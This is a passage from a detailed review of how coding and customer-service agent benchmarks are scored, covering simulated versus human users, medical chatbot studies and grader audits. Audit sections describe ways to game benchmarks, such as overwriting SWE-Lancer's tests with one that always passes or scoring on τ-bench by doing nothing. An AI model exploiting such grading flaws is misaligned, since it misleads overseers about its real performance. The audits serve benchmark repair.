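Fable 5.1 leads after one turn, Opus 5 after two, and GPT-6-Astra after eight. Users who want a quick fix might therefore prefer a different agent from users who are willing to keep talking. But the differences are often tiny. GPT-6-Astra finishes one task ahead of Opus 5. Fable 5.1 also refused some tasks, and these refusals count as failures. Wu and colleagues compared all 55 pairs of agents and found statistically reliable differences in only five pairs for first-turn success and five for success by the end.

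The length-discounted score in the last column rewards agents for finishing early, and it separated 17 pairs. An unsolved task earns zero, and a solved one earns

(K + 1 − k)/K

where K is the number of turns allowed and k is the number used. A turn in which the agent leaves the code unchanged, for example to ask a question, counts as half.

In one task with K = 5, the user complains that a program's date objects cannot be saved in the JSON format and suggests an option that returns text. The agent adds the option with a fixed date format. The user then asks to choose the format, and the agent allows it. When the user reports that the program still rejects calls with a setting named "pattern", the agent adds the setting and every test passes. The agent has used three turns, so k = 3 and it earns (5 + 1 − 3)/5 = 0.6. If it had asked one good question and then solved the task in a single edit,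 k would have been 1.5 and the score 0.9, because the formula deducts less for a question than for a wrong attempt.

Wu and colleagues treat a single-turn evaluation as one point on the curve of success against turns, but their first-turn scores don't measure how well agents do with a full specification. The 22 two-issue tasks can't be solved in one turn, because the user mentions the second issue only after the agent has fixed the first. That limits the first-turn score to 50 of the 72 tasks, or 69%. In those 50 tasks, the opening message may still be vague or leave out requirements.

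A separate test on 42 single-turn tasks with full descriptions shows that first-turn scores on UserSWE can be misleading. Fable 5.1 solved 78.6% of the 42 tasks, Opus 5 solved 64.3% and GPT-6-Astra solved 61.9%. GPT-6-Astra solved one task fewer than Opus 5 on this test, but half as many as Opus 5 on the first turn of UserSWE. The two tests use different tasks, so the difference between a model's scores on them does not measure the effect of a user.

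Counting corrections is another way to measure the burden on the user. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 109 tasks from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. A simulated user comments only when the agent's work calls for one of the original user's comments. An explicit correction counts as 1 and a hint of doubt as 0.2. Opus 4.8 solved 63% of tasks with an average of 1.38 corrections, while MiniMax-2.7 solved 40% with 2.17. Across seven models, the correlation between success and corrections was −0.92, so the count adds little to the ranking, but a buyer can use it to estimate how much supervision to expect.

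SWE-Together has no single-turn baseline, so it cannot show whether the conversation made the tasks harder. The code changes from the original sessions pass only about 78% of the time, partly because code alone cannot meet some of the grading criteria, such as explaining a change to the user. Opus 4.8's score of 63% should therefore be compared with about 78% rather than 100%.

### How the user's manner affects the score

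Two users can know the same facts and express them differently. UserSWE's developer switches between eight personas, which differ in how clearly they describe the symptom and whether they have a correct theory of its cause, a mistaken one, or none. Some personas with a mistaken theory drop it when the agent gives a good argument, while others insist on evidence from the code or a test.

Wu and colleagues ran four agents on the 50 single-issue tasks with a user who was always clear and correct, then compared the results with those for the changing personas.

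| Agent | Length-discounted score, clear and correct user | Changing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.688 | 0.668 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 0.656 | 0.580 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | 0.628 | 0.562 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.428 | 0.470 |

Three agents did better with the ideal user, and one did worse. Wu and colleagues conclude that an idealised user makes a benchmark too easy and raises some agents' scores more than others'. It is plausible that an idealised user raises scores, but the evidence that the effect differs between agents is weak. On the full set of 72 tasks, DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash did better when the opening was vague than when it was clear, the opposite of what this experiment suggests. That comparison is also weak, because the vague and clear openings belonged to different tasks.

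The model that plays the user can matter as much as the persona. In SWE-INTERACT, Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of tasks when Opus 4.7 played the developer and 30.7% when GPT 5.5 did. GPT 5.5 as the agent solved 25.3% and 24.0% with the same two users, so the leading agent depended on which model played the user. Raghavendra and colleagues found that GPT 5.5 as the user followed the persona more closely, inspected the agent's work four to five times as often, and gave more detailed criticism. That may have helped Opus 4.8 make better use of the conversation, but its eight-point gain amounts to only six tasks, and each pairing was run once.

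In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed 89 recorded sessions with new agents and reached a similar conclusion about rankings. Which of the five models performed best depended on how users specified what they wanted and developed it over the session.

### When a user makes the task easier

An agent can also score higher with a user than with full instructions. In *SWE-JOURNEY*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 30 long programming tasks with about 20 subtasks each, and had agents work on them with four kinds of simulated user. They also gave 11 of their 13 models all the requirements at once. The table shows the average share of tests for new functionality that those 11 models passed.

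| Source of the requirements | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Non-coder | 21.8% |
| Product manager | 28.4% |
| New developer | 34.1% |
| Complete instructions, no user | 60.3% |
| Software architect | 75.9% |

All 11 models did better with the architect, a simulated user, than with complete instructions, by 0.6 to 26 points. The architect divides the work into pieces and checks each one. But it can also run the benchmark's hidden tests, which few real architects could do, and tell the agent which behaviour is still wrong. An agent working alone gets no such feedback.

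The agents also had different work limits. Agents working with a user could run up to 250 commands after each message, and sessions with the architect averaged about 26 turns, which allowed about 6,500 commands. Agents with complete instructions could run 2,000 steps in total. Nobody knows how much of the architect's advantage would remain with equal limits and no access to the tests.

The low scores with the other users also have several possible causes. The simulated non-coder starts with a confident but wrong idea, changes direction later and never checks the work. It may also lose confidence and abandon the session before stating all its requirements. Deng and colleagues made this user change direction to be more demanding, although the few non-coders in their source data had unusually stable goals. They acknowledge that the comparison cannot separate the effects of expertise, information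 and feedback. It shows that agents can fail badly with a difficult user, but not how they would do with a typical non-coder.

The 11 models ranked in a similar order whether they were given complete instructions or worked through a conversation, despite the large differences in scores. The rank correlation was 0.87, where 1 would mean the same order. A single-turn benchmark can therefore be a reasonable guide to which model is better, even if it poorly predicts how much of a job the model will finish for a particular user.

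*SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) reports a pilot on 11 tasks in which the simulated user can see the reference solution. In one conversation, the user dictated the exact line of code that the agent should write. The agent solved three or four tasks with a user, depending on the persona, and three with the original task description. Eleven tasks are too few to show any effect, but Brehme and colleagues warn that dividing a task into smaller requests may make it easier.

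### Making the two scores comparable

A fair comparison needs the same tasks, initial code and scoring rules. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much scores can differ when the initial code and scoring rules are different. Its 26 tasks each consist of 5 to 15 rounds of changing requirements. In the single-round test, the agent begins every round with a correct reference version of the earlier work. In the multi-round test, it builds on its own code, and its first failure ends the attempt and earns zero for all remaining rounds. Opus 4.6 scored 78.9% on the first test and 44.0% on the second, even though the second counted the best of four attempts at each round.

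The gap could mean that agents struggle to maintain their own code, but the stopping rule alone would also create a large one. Suppose an agent has a 78.9% chance of passing each round, whatever happened before. Over nine rounds, about the average length, one attempt would earn

(0.789 + 0.789² + … + 0.789⁹)/9 ≈ 37%

Taking the best of four attempts would raise this score to as much as 74% if the attempts failed independently, but would barely raise it if they always failed in the same place. The score of 44.0% falls within that range, so we cannot tell from the two scores alone whether the agent's own earlier code caused additional failures. A cleaner comparison would apply the same stopping rule to an agent that starts each round from the reference code.

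The agent must also be able to obtain the same information in both versions by the end. Designers can check this by recording which requirements the simulated user conveyed. Wu, Zhao and colleagues did this for SWE-Together and found that their simulator restated 71% to 74% of the original user's requests. Some of the remaining requests may have been unnecessary because the agent had already done the work. Designers should separate those cases from real omissions and run the list control described above.

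Benchmarks need to handle exact names carefully, because full instructions often give the names that the tests use and a user may not. In one UserSWE task, the test called a battery-level function by the name in the maintainers' patch, but the agent wrote an equivalent function under another name. The harness changed the name in the test, confirmed that the revised test failed on the original code and passed on the agent's, and gave credit after a second model reviewed the change. Wu and colleagues approved about half of the requests for such changes. The single-turn version should allow the same changes, or the interactive version will have a more lenient grader.

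The simulated user should know only what a real user would know, and should not have access to hidden tests or the reference solution. If the simulated user can test the software, the designers should give the single-turn agent equivalent feedback. They should also report results under equal limits on total steps or cost, because a conversation can otherwise give the agent several times as much compute.

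The scaffold should be the same in both versions and should make it practical for the agent to ask questions. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) replaced the descriptions of all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with short, incomplete requests and simulated a user who knew only the original issue. Four models solved an average of 32.9% of the tasks with a standard scaffold and 46.9% with a scaffold that had them list what they needed to know and ask for it. Both scaffolds offered the same tools, including one for messaging the user. If a benchmark used the standard scaffold, a drop in score between the full-specification version and the user version would therefore partly reflect missing instructions to ask, which a developer could add without changing the model.

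Both versions need repeated runs, and the interactive one needs more than one model playing the user. Designers should compare the versions task by task, so that a few unusually hard tasks affect both scores equally. If they reported success after each turn, alongside a true full-specification score, readers would see how much an agent loses when details are missing and how much it recovers as the user supplies them.

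## Studies with human users

Adding a simulated user to a benchmark should reduce overestimation, because the agent has to find out what the user wants. But a language model playing a customer may be clearer, more patient and more careful than real customers, which would bring back some of the overestimation. Researchers can measure this effect by replacing the simulator with people and keeping the agent, tasks and grader the same. Two groups did this with τ-bench in 2026, and an Oxford-led team made a similar comparison for medical advice.

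### People in place of the simulated customer

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. Three groups each covered every task, for 495 conversations in total. Each participant read the customer's instructions, chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2, and answered a survey about the service. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

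The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. That top score overstates the typical gap because it is the most extreme of many results. Chance alone could also move the human figure by about four percentage points either way.

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing this customer typed little more than a name and postcode when asked for details, could not say which order it was, and needed eight messages. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full, friendly sentences and needed three messages. The next table compares how often people and GPT-4o showed certain behaviours.

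| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues turn each comparison into a similarity score. If a behaviour has rate M with the simulator and H with people, the score is

100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H)

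For polite messages, this gives 100 × 30.6/64.3, or about 48. They average the scores within four groups of behaviour: style (D1), how much information the customer gives at once (D2), clarification (D3) and reactions to errors (D4). The User-Sim Index then combines these with two other measures:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + Eval + 100(1 − ECE)]/6

Eval measures how closely the model's survey answers match people's. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people. To calculate it, the researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, take the absolute difference between the two rates at each level, and average the results, weighting each level by its number of tasks.

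The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

A designer who mainly wants an accurate success rate should look at the parts of the index separately, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 0.081, the same as the error between groups of people, but its style lowered its index to 60.3. GPT-5.1 had a higher index, 73.5, but about twice the calibration error.

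Language models were also too generous as reviewers. When GPT-5.1 rated people's conversations with the agent, it overrated the agent's human-likeness by 55% of the rating scale and its overall performance by 18%. However, it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

People also disagreed with τ-bench's own grader, and judged that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded. Known grading faults probably explain some of these cases. But a customer can't see the whole database or policy, so some satisfied participants may have missed real mistakes.

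### Differences by difficulty and dialect

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used fewer tasks but a more varied group of people, from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first ran a GPT-4o agent on all 115 retail tasks in τ-bench, changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

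The choice of user simulator affects agents' scores more on some benchmarks than on others. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), a GPT-4.1 agent scored between 26.7% and 40.0% on 60 tasks, depending on which of four models simulated the user. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), the standard deviation of one agent's score across simulators was only 2.2 points, and a manual check found errors in 4 of 312 simulated replies. Designers therefore need to measure this effect on their own benchmark.

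To compare simulated customers with people, Seshadri and colleagues selected 18 of the retail tasks based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. They chose three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five, so the average simulated success rate was 50% by design. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

The differences were larger at some levels of difficulty. On the tasks that the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

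The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) (39.4%), and the difference remained statistically significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. With AAVE speakers, the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% versus 33.4%, although that age group included only 22 AAVE speakers.

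The study can't isolate the effect of dialect, because all participants in the first group were white and all in the second were Black. But it shows how an average can hide errors. The simulated rate of 50% was almost exactly right for one group and more than 10 points too high for the other. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

### Where the two studies agree and conflict

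Both studies found that simulated customers were too polite and that agents usually did better with them, on average, than with human customers. The studies appear to conflict on hard tasks, where Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents' performance.

How the tasks were chosen may explain much of that underestimation. A measured success rate of zero can be too low but never too high. An agent that would succeed in 30% of simulated runs of a task still has a 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% chance of failing five times in a row. A set of tasks that the agent failed five times will therefore include some on which it was unlucky, and it would probably do better on those in any new set of runs, whether a person or a simulator played the customer. For the same reason, a measured rate of 100% can be too high but never too low.

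Some evidence suggests that the levels were unstable. When Seshadri and colleagues reran the simulation with an instruction to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level, though the instruction itself may have caused some of the changes. The overestimate on moderate tasks is harder to attribute to this kind of selection, but it is based on only three tasks.

Zhou and colleagues set difficulty by the average over all their simulators, so luck affects their difficulty ratings much less. However, their calibration error ignores the direction of each difference, so it cannot show whether simulation underestimates agents on hard tasks. Running new simulations after sorting the tasks would give a fairer comparison. For now, the evidence that simulation overestimates agents on average is stronger than the evidence that it underestimates them on hard tasks.

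The studies also suggest different reasons for agents' lower scores with people. Zhou and colleagues emphasise that simulators cooperate and reveal information early. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and found that the user alone was responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators.

Some user mistakes belong in a realistic test, since real customers also forget things and give unclear answers. Other mistakes are caused by the experiment. A participant may skim the instructions and ask for the wrong keyboard, but a real customer is much less likely to ask for the wrong one. The agent may therefore succeed less often with participants than with real customers.

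Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by having GPT-5 screen out conversations in which participants played the role badly or answered the survey carelessly. In a test on 51 conversations, GPT-5 wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted, so the screening may have removed some customers who were difficult in realistic ways.

### Medical decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest comparison of a model alone, a model with simulated users and a model with people, though it tested chatbots rather than agents with tools. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in Britain descriptions of medical problems. The ten problems ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the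 conditions they had considered.

Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the three models and repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
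|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using the model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person using the model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and were worse at naming relevant conditions. Testing with simulated patients reduced the overestimate of users' performance by a little over half for naming conditions, but did not reduce it for choosing the level of care.

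The simulated patients' scores were also poor predictors of which problems people would find difficult. For each model, Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating people's scores on the ten problems to the simulated patients' scores. A slope of 1 would mean that if simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one problem than on another, people did too. The slopes for the level of care were between 0.20 and 0.33. Those for conditions were between −0.17 and −0.01, so there was no sign of a useful relationship. These estimates are imprecise because each is based on only ten problems. But the simulated patients clearly varied too little, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and problem, all ten were right about the level of care or all ten were wrong.

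Information was lost both from user to chatbot and from chatbot to user. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their score when given the full description. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users left necessary details out of their first message, and only 7 of the 16 added more later. Many users then failed to act on a correct suggestion. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The conditions in users' final answers were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%.

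A benchmark such as τ-bench would not detect the second kind of loss, because it gives credit when the required information appears in the agent's messages, whether or not the customer understands it.

The 94.9% figure may exaggerate the gap, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that named more conditions had more chances to be right.

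### Results for newer health systems

Participants in the Oxford-led study used the chatbots in 2024, and the models are now old. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that OpenAI has retired the ChatGPT model that the researchers tested and considers its newer models much better at health questions. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that OpenAI also gave journalists data showing that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

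Follow-up questions can reduce the first kind of loss. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 people who had described their own symptoms in the Fitbit app were randomly assigned to one of five versions of a Google system. The four versions that interviewed the user were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead the conversation.

This result is encouraging but does not overturn the Oxford one. Breda and colleagues counted the system as successful if its list of five possible diagnoses included the right one. They did not measure whether users recognised the right diagnosis or chose suitable care, which is where many of the British participants went wrong.

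Other recent tests used no human participants. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, OpenAI's consumer health tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that five newer models averaged 63.6% on an exam-style test of such recommendations and 70.1% when the messages were written more like a patient's. More natural wording can therefore raise a score as well as lower it. It is still unknown whether people would make better decisions with current models.

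### Scoring the simulator separately

Jain and Sandhu (2026) propose in *UserProxyBench* to grade the simulated user as well as the agent. For each of 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote criteria based on the user's hidden instructions, such as waiting for the agent to ask before giving a phone number. The User Fidelity Score is the share of conversations in which the simulator meets every criterion that applies. This standard is strict. Tasks have 5.7 criteria on average, so a simulator that meets each one 97% of the time would score only about 84%.

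Changing the user simulator raised the average success rate from 64.4% to 79.6%, with GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated user broke its instructions. In one, it told the agent that it was turning off a phone's Airplane Mode but never did.

An agent's score is a poor guide to the quality of the user simulator. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 94.7% of the time whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini simulated the user, but the fidelity score was 47.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 73.7% for GPT-4.1-mini.

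The simulators' most common fault was giving information too early. Jain and Sandhu found that this had little effect on success, which was about four points lower on average when it occurred, though the direction of the difference was inconsistent. This casts some doubt on the idea that simulated customers are easy because they disclose information early. People's mistakes may matter more, or a strong agent might have obtained the same information anyway. The comparison is inconclusive because simulators may disclose too much mainly on certain kinds of task.

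Limits on what the user discloses still matter if a benchmark is meant to test whether the agent asks good questions. In successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the user had disclosed too much, so it got the same credit for less work. A written instruction to withhold details is often not enough, but designers can enforce it in software by giving the simulator each fact only after the agent asks for it, or by checking each reply before the agent sees it.

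A high fidelity score shows that a simulator follows its instructions, not that it behaves like a person, and many real customers do volunteer their phone numbers. The grading also misses errors. Jain and Sandhu identified 54 conversations in which the simulated user had skipped a required action, and 23 of these passed every criterion. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that three sets of tests for simulators all failed to detect a simulator that gave more favourable feedback to a chosen agent, even though this changed the agents' scores and rankings.

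### More realistic simulators

Telling a simulator to act more like a person can make it worse. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%. The index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

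Seshadri and colleagues also had mixed results. Telling the simulator to be less polite brought simulated success rates closer to those with speakers of African American Vernacular English, but further from those with speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator an Indian name and city improved the match with Indian participants, but giving it a Kenyan name and city worsened the match with Kenyan participants.

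Training a model specifically to play users may work better. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes simulators trained on real conversations that substantially lowered AI assistants' scores. But lower scores are not necessarily more accurate. The four specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested gave the agent lower success rates than people did, apparently because the simulators were bad at following complicated instructions.

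*MIMESIS* (2026) reports better results from a user simulator that combines training on human conversations with 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. When tested with nine other user models, agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. This is useful evidence that the training carries over to unfamiliar users, although those nine users were also simulated.

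### Human checks on a sample

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and level of difficulty. Designers can then report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions stay the same.

They can also use the sample to correct the simulated score:

estimated success with people = simulated success on all tasks + average of (human − simulated) on the sample

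If simulated and human results rise and fall together from task to task, this estimate is more precise than one based on the human sample alone. If they are unrelated, as they seemed to be for the medical conditions, the correction adds noise, and designers should report the human average instead.

Even a modest sample can reveal a large error. If an agent succeeds in about 65% of conversations, 100 independent conversations give a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and 400 give about 5. Ranking agents with similar success rates takes many more conversations. Estimating the difference between two agents that both succeed about 65% of the time to within 3 points would take about 1,900 conversations with each, or somewhat fewer if both attempt the same tasks.

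### Cost and role-played goals

Paying participants need not be the main expense. Participants in the Oxford-led study received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. But the study also needed seven doctors to prepare and check the medical problems, and about six months passed between the last conversation and the first public version of the results. Several new models may come out in that time, and each would need its own test. Studies of programming agents would cost far more per person, because they require skilled developers for much longer sessions. Neither τ-bench study can validate the simulated developers in coding benchmarks, and the manner of those simulated developers also affects agents' scores.

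People playing a role differ from real users in ways that could raise or lower an agent's success rate, and a larger sample cannot remove this uncertainty. Participants in the τ-bench studies had no money at stake and could not draw on their own preferences. Those in the medical study knew only what was in the description they were given, so they could not answer a chatbot's question about a symptom the description left out. A real patient could answer, but might also be frightened, in pain or reluctant to mention something embarrassing.

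Studying people with real goals avoids this problem, but researchers then often lack a correct answer to grade against. Of the 13,917 people who described their own symptoms to Google's system, only 1,228 reported a diagnosis from a clinician.

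## Audits of tasks and graders

Benchmark tasks come with a fixed standard for grading. That standard may be wrong, or the grader may apply it badly. To measure how much these errors affect scores, auditors regrade an agent's finished work by a better rule. Because the work is the same, any change in the score comes from the grading.

Suppose an audit covers N verdicts. If the better rule turns x passes into failures and y failures into passes, the score changes by

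(y − x)/N

Rechecking every result takes a lot of work, so auditors often recheck only the passes or only the failures. The choice limits what they can find, because rechecking passes can only lower a score and rechecking failures can only raise it. Other auditors submit work they know to be right or wrong to the grader, or ask experts to read the tasks. These methods can reveal many faults, but they do not show how much the faults changed any real agent's score.

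### Weak tests in SWE-bench Verified

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) regraded passing patches from 45 coding agents on the December 2024 SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. They had GPT-4o write extra tests for the same issues. When an agent's patch and the maintainers' patch behaved differently on a new test, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests had been too weak.

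To resolve one issue, an agent had to make a curve-fitting function in the charting library seaborn handle missing data. The original test removed both the x and y values from the same rows. A patch from an IBM agent passed this test but failed with an error when a row lacked only its x value.

Yu and colleagues found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. Agents had passed these tasks with 584 patches, of which 92 were wrong. The harness also had a fault in its log parser, which could read a line of description as a test name when a result ran over two lines. This fault had corrupted the lists of required tests for 271 tasks and let 79 wrong patches pass. Allowing for overlap, the two problems had let 169 wrong patches pass.

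That is 169 changed verdicts out of 22,500, or an average of 0.75 percentage points per agent, even though more than half of the tasks had faulty records. The rankings changed more, with 11 of the 45 places affected, because many agents had similar scores. Amazon's agent had led with 55.0% to devlo's 54.2%, but the two tied at 53.6% after Amazon's agent lost seven patches and devlo lost three.

These corrections are probably incomplete. Yu and colleagues could write extra tests only for the 81.6% of tasks that at least one agent had passed. They also did not recheck failed patches, so they could not find correct ones that the tests had rejected.

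### Ten popular benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to find faults in ten benchmarks, then tested those faults. The next table gives the main fault in each benchmark, along with Yu and colleagues' result for SWE-bench Verified.

| Benchmark | Main fault | Effect on the score | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests pass some wrong patches | Too high | 0.75 points on average |
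| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | Too high | Up to 100 points |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | Too high | 31 points |
| τ-bench | An agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing | Too high | 38% for an idle agent on airline tasks, 6% on shop tasks |
| WebArena | The text search ignores irrelevant content, and the judge accepts some wrong or empty answers | Too high | 1.4% to 5.2% |
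| OSWorld | Changes to websites broke the grader | Too low | 28 points in the Chrome section |
| BIRD | Some reference queries are wrong and some questions ambiguous | Probably too low | Not measured |
| GAIA | Tool versions and request limits are not stated | Probably too low | Not measured |
| MLE-bench | Tool versions are not stated | Probably too low | Not measured |
| Cybench | None found in the tasks or grader | None known | None known |

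These figures come from different kinds of test, so they can't be used to rank the benchmarks by how wrong their published scores are. Zhu and colleagues got the 31-point figure for KernelBench by running new tests on a large published collection of AI-written programs. To make the tests, they sampled three programs for each of the easier tasks, asked the model o3-mini to find flaws and write tests that would expose them, and checked those tests by hand. One program that had passed the original tests could read memory outside its data when it ran more parallel threads than there were values to process. Another agent's programs might contain more or fewer such errors, so the figure applies only to this collection.

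SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP file, but anyone could list and replace the contents without the password. An agent could swap the tests for one that always passes and score 100%. That figure is the most the fault could add to a score, and it does not show that any ranked agent replaced the tests.

WebArena's errors were smaller. In one task, the user asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive takes 8, for a total of 53, and the model used as a grader marked this answer correct.

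OSWorld's 28-point drop looks like an upper limit, and it applies only to the benchmark's Chrome section. The 13 broken tasks make up 28% of the 46 in that section, so the agent's score could have fallen by 28 points only if it would have completed all 13 on the old websites.

### The agent that does nothing

In τ-bench, an agent can earn full marks without reading the customer's message. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a non-refundable ticket and get the money back. The agent should look up the booking, see that the airline's rules forbid a refund, and decline. The correct final database is therefore the same as the starting one, so an agent that stops immediately passes if the task requires no particular text in its messages.

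Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the shop tasks. It passes the same tasks every time, so repeating the runs would not expose the problem.

They also reported a score of 40% on the airline tasks for a different agent, which changes nothing in the database and sends all of it to the customer. This agent passes the same 19 of 50 tasks (38%) and one more, in which the grader searches the agent's messages for a required piece of text that the database contains. In the shop, where more of the tasks check for text, sending the database raises the score from 6% to 9.6%.

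Many real agents do worse than an idle agent, which passes 19 of the 50 tasks (38%). On Princeton's leaderboard for the original tasks, *TAU-bench Airline*, 13 of the 26 entries score 36% or less, including one of the two for GPT-5. The lowest entry passed five tasks (10%), so it must have failed at least 14 of the 19 that an idle agent passes, probably by making changes that the rules forbid.

Subtracting 38 points from every score would be a mistake, because agents with the same score may have passed different numbers of the 19 tasks that an idle agent passes. An agent at the top of the leaderboard, with 56%, passed 28 tasks. If those included all 19, it completed only 9 of the other 31, or 29%. If they included none of the 19, it completed 28 of the other 31, or 90%. Designers could show the difference by reporting the two groups of tasks separately.

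### What has been repaired

τ-bench has had several repairs. Cuadron and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, rechecked both the airline and the shop tasks and released a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. They had found contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks, and customers in the shop who asked to pay by "the credit card" when they had several on file. The project's own page, *tau2 bench*, lists more than 75 fixes based on that work. Its maintainers removed wrong answers from the key, clarified instructions and changed conditions that had made some tasks impossible.

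Princeton took a simpler approach and dropped the 24 airline tasks with known faults. In some, the answer key required the agent to cancel flights that the policy did not allow it to cancel. In others, the requested dates had already passed. The best agent scores 83.1% on the remaining 26 tasks, according to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Dropping tasks is quick, but each of the 26 left is worth nearly four percentage points.

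An agent that does nothing can still pass some tasks in the current version, τ²-bench. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the graders for 146 of its airline and banking tasks. For each task they submitted the reference solution, an empty attempt, correct attempts with harmless additions, and near-misses with one step missing or one detail wrong. The graders judged every attempt correctly on 89 tasks. On another 33, they rejected the empty attempt but accepted at least one near-miss, and they caught about half of the near-misses on average. On 23 airline tasks, they gave the empty attempt full marks.

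That is more than the 19 tasks in the original benchmark. The repairs may have contributed, because removing a wrong action from the answer key can leave a task in which the agent should change nothing. The new key would be more accurate, but an agent that does nothing could pass.

Developers have also released repaired editions of WebArena and OSWorld, called WebArena Verified and OSWorld-Verified. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes such editions as improvements, but its audit found wrong verdicts in runs from OSWorld-Verified.

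### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to fix problems in the original SWE-bench. In 2024, it asked 93 developers to review 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark. According to Zhang and colleagues, the reviewers marked 61.1% of the tasks as having tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and drew the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

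By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, after rising only six points in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the audited tasks, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. The faulty tasks come to 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16.4%.

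| Fault | Number of tasks | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation ("narrow" tests) | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
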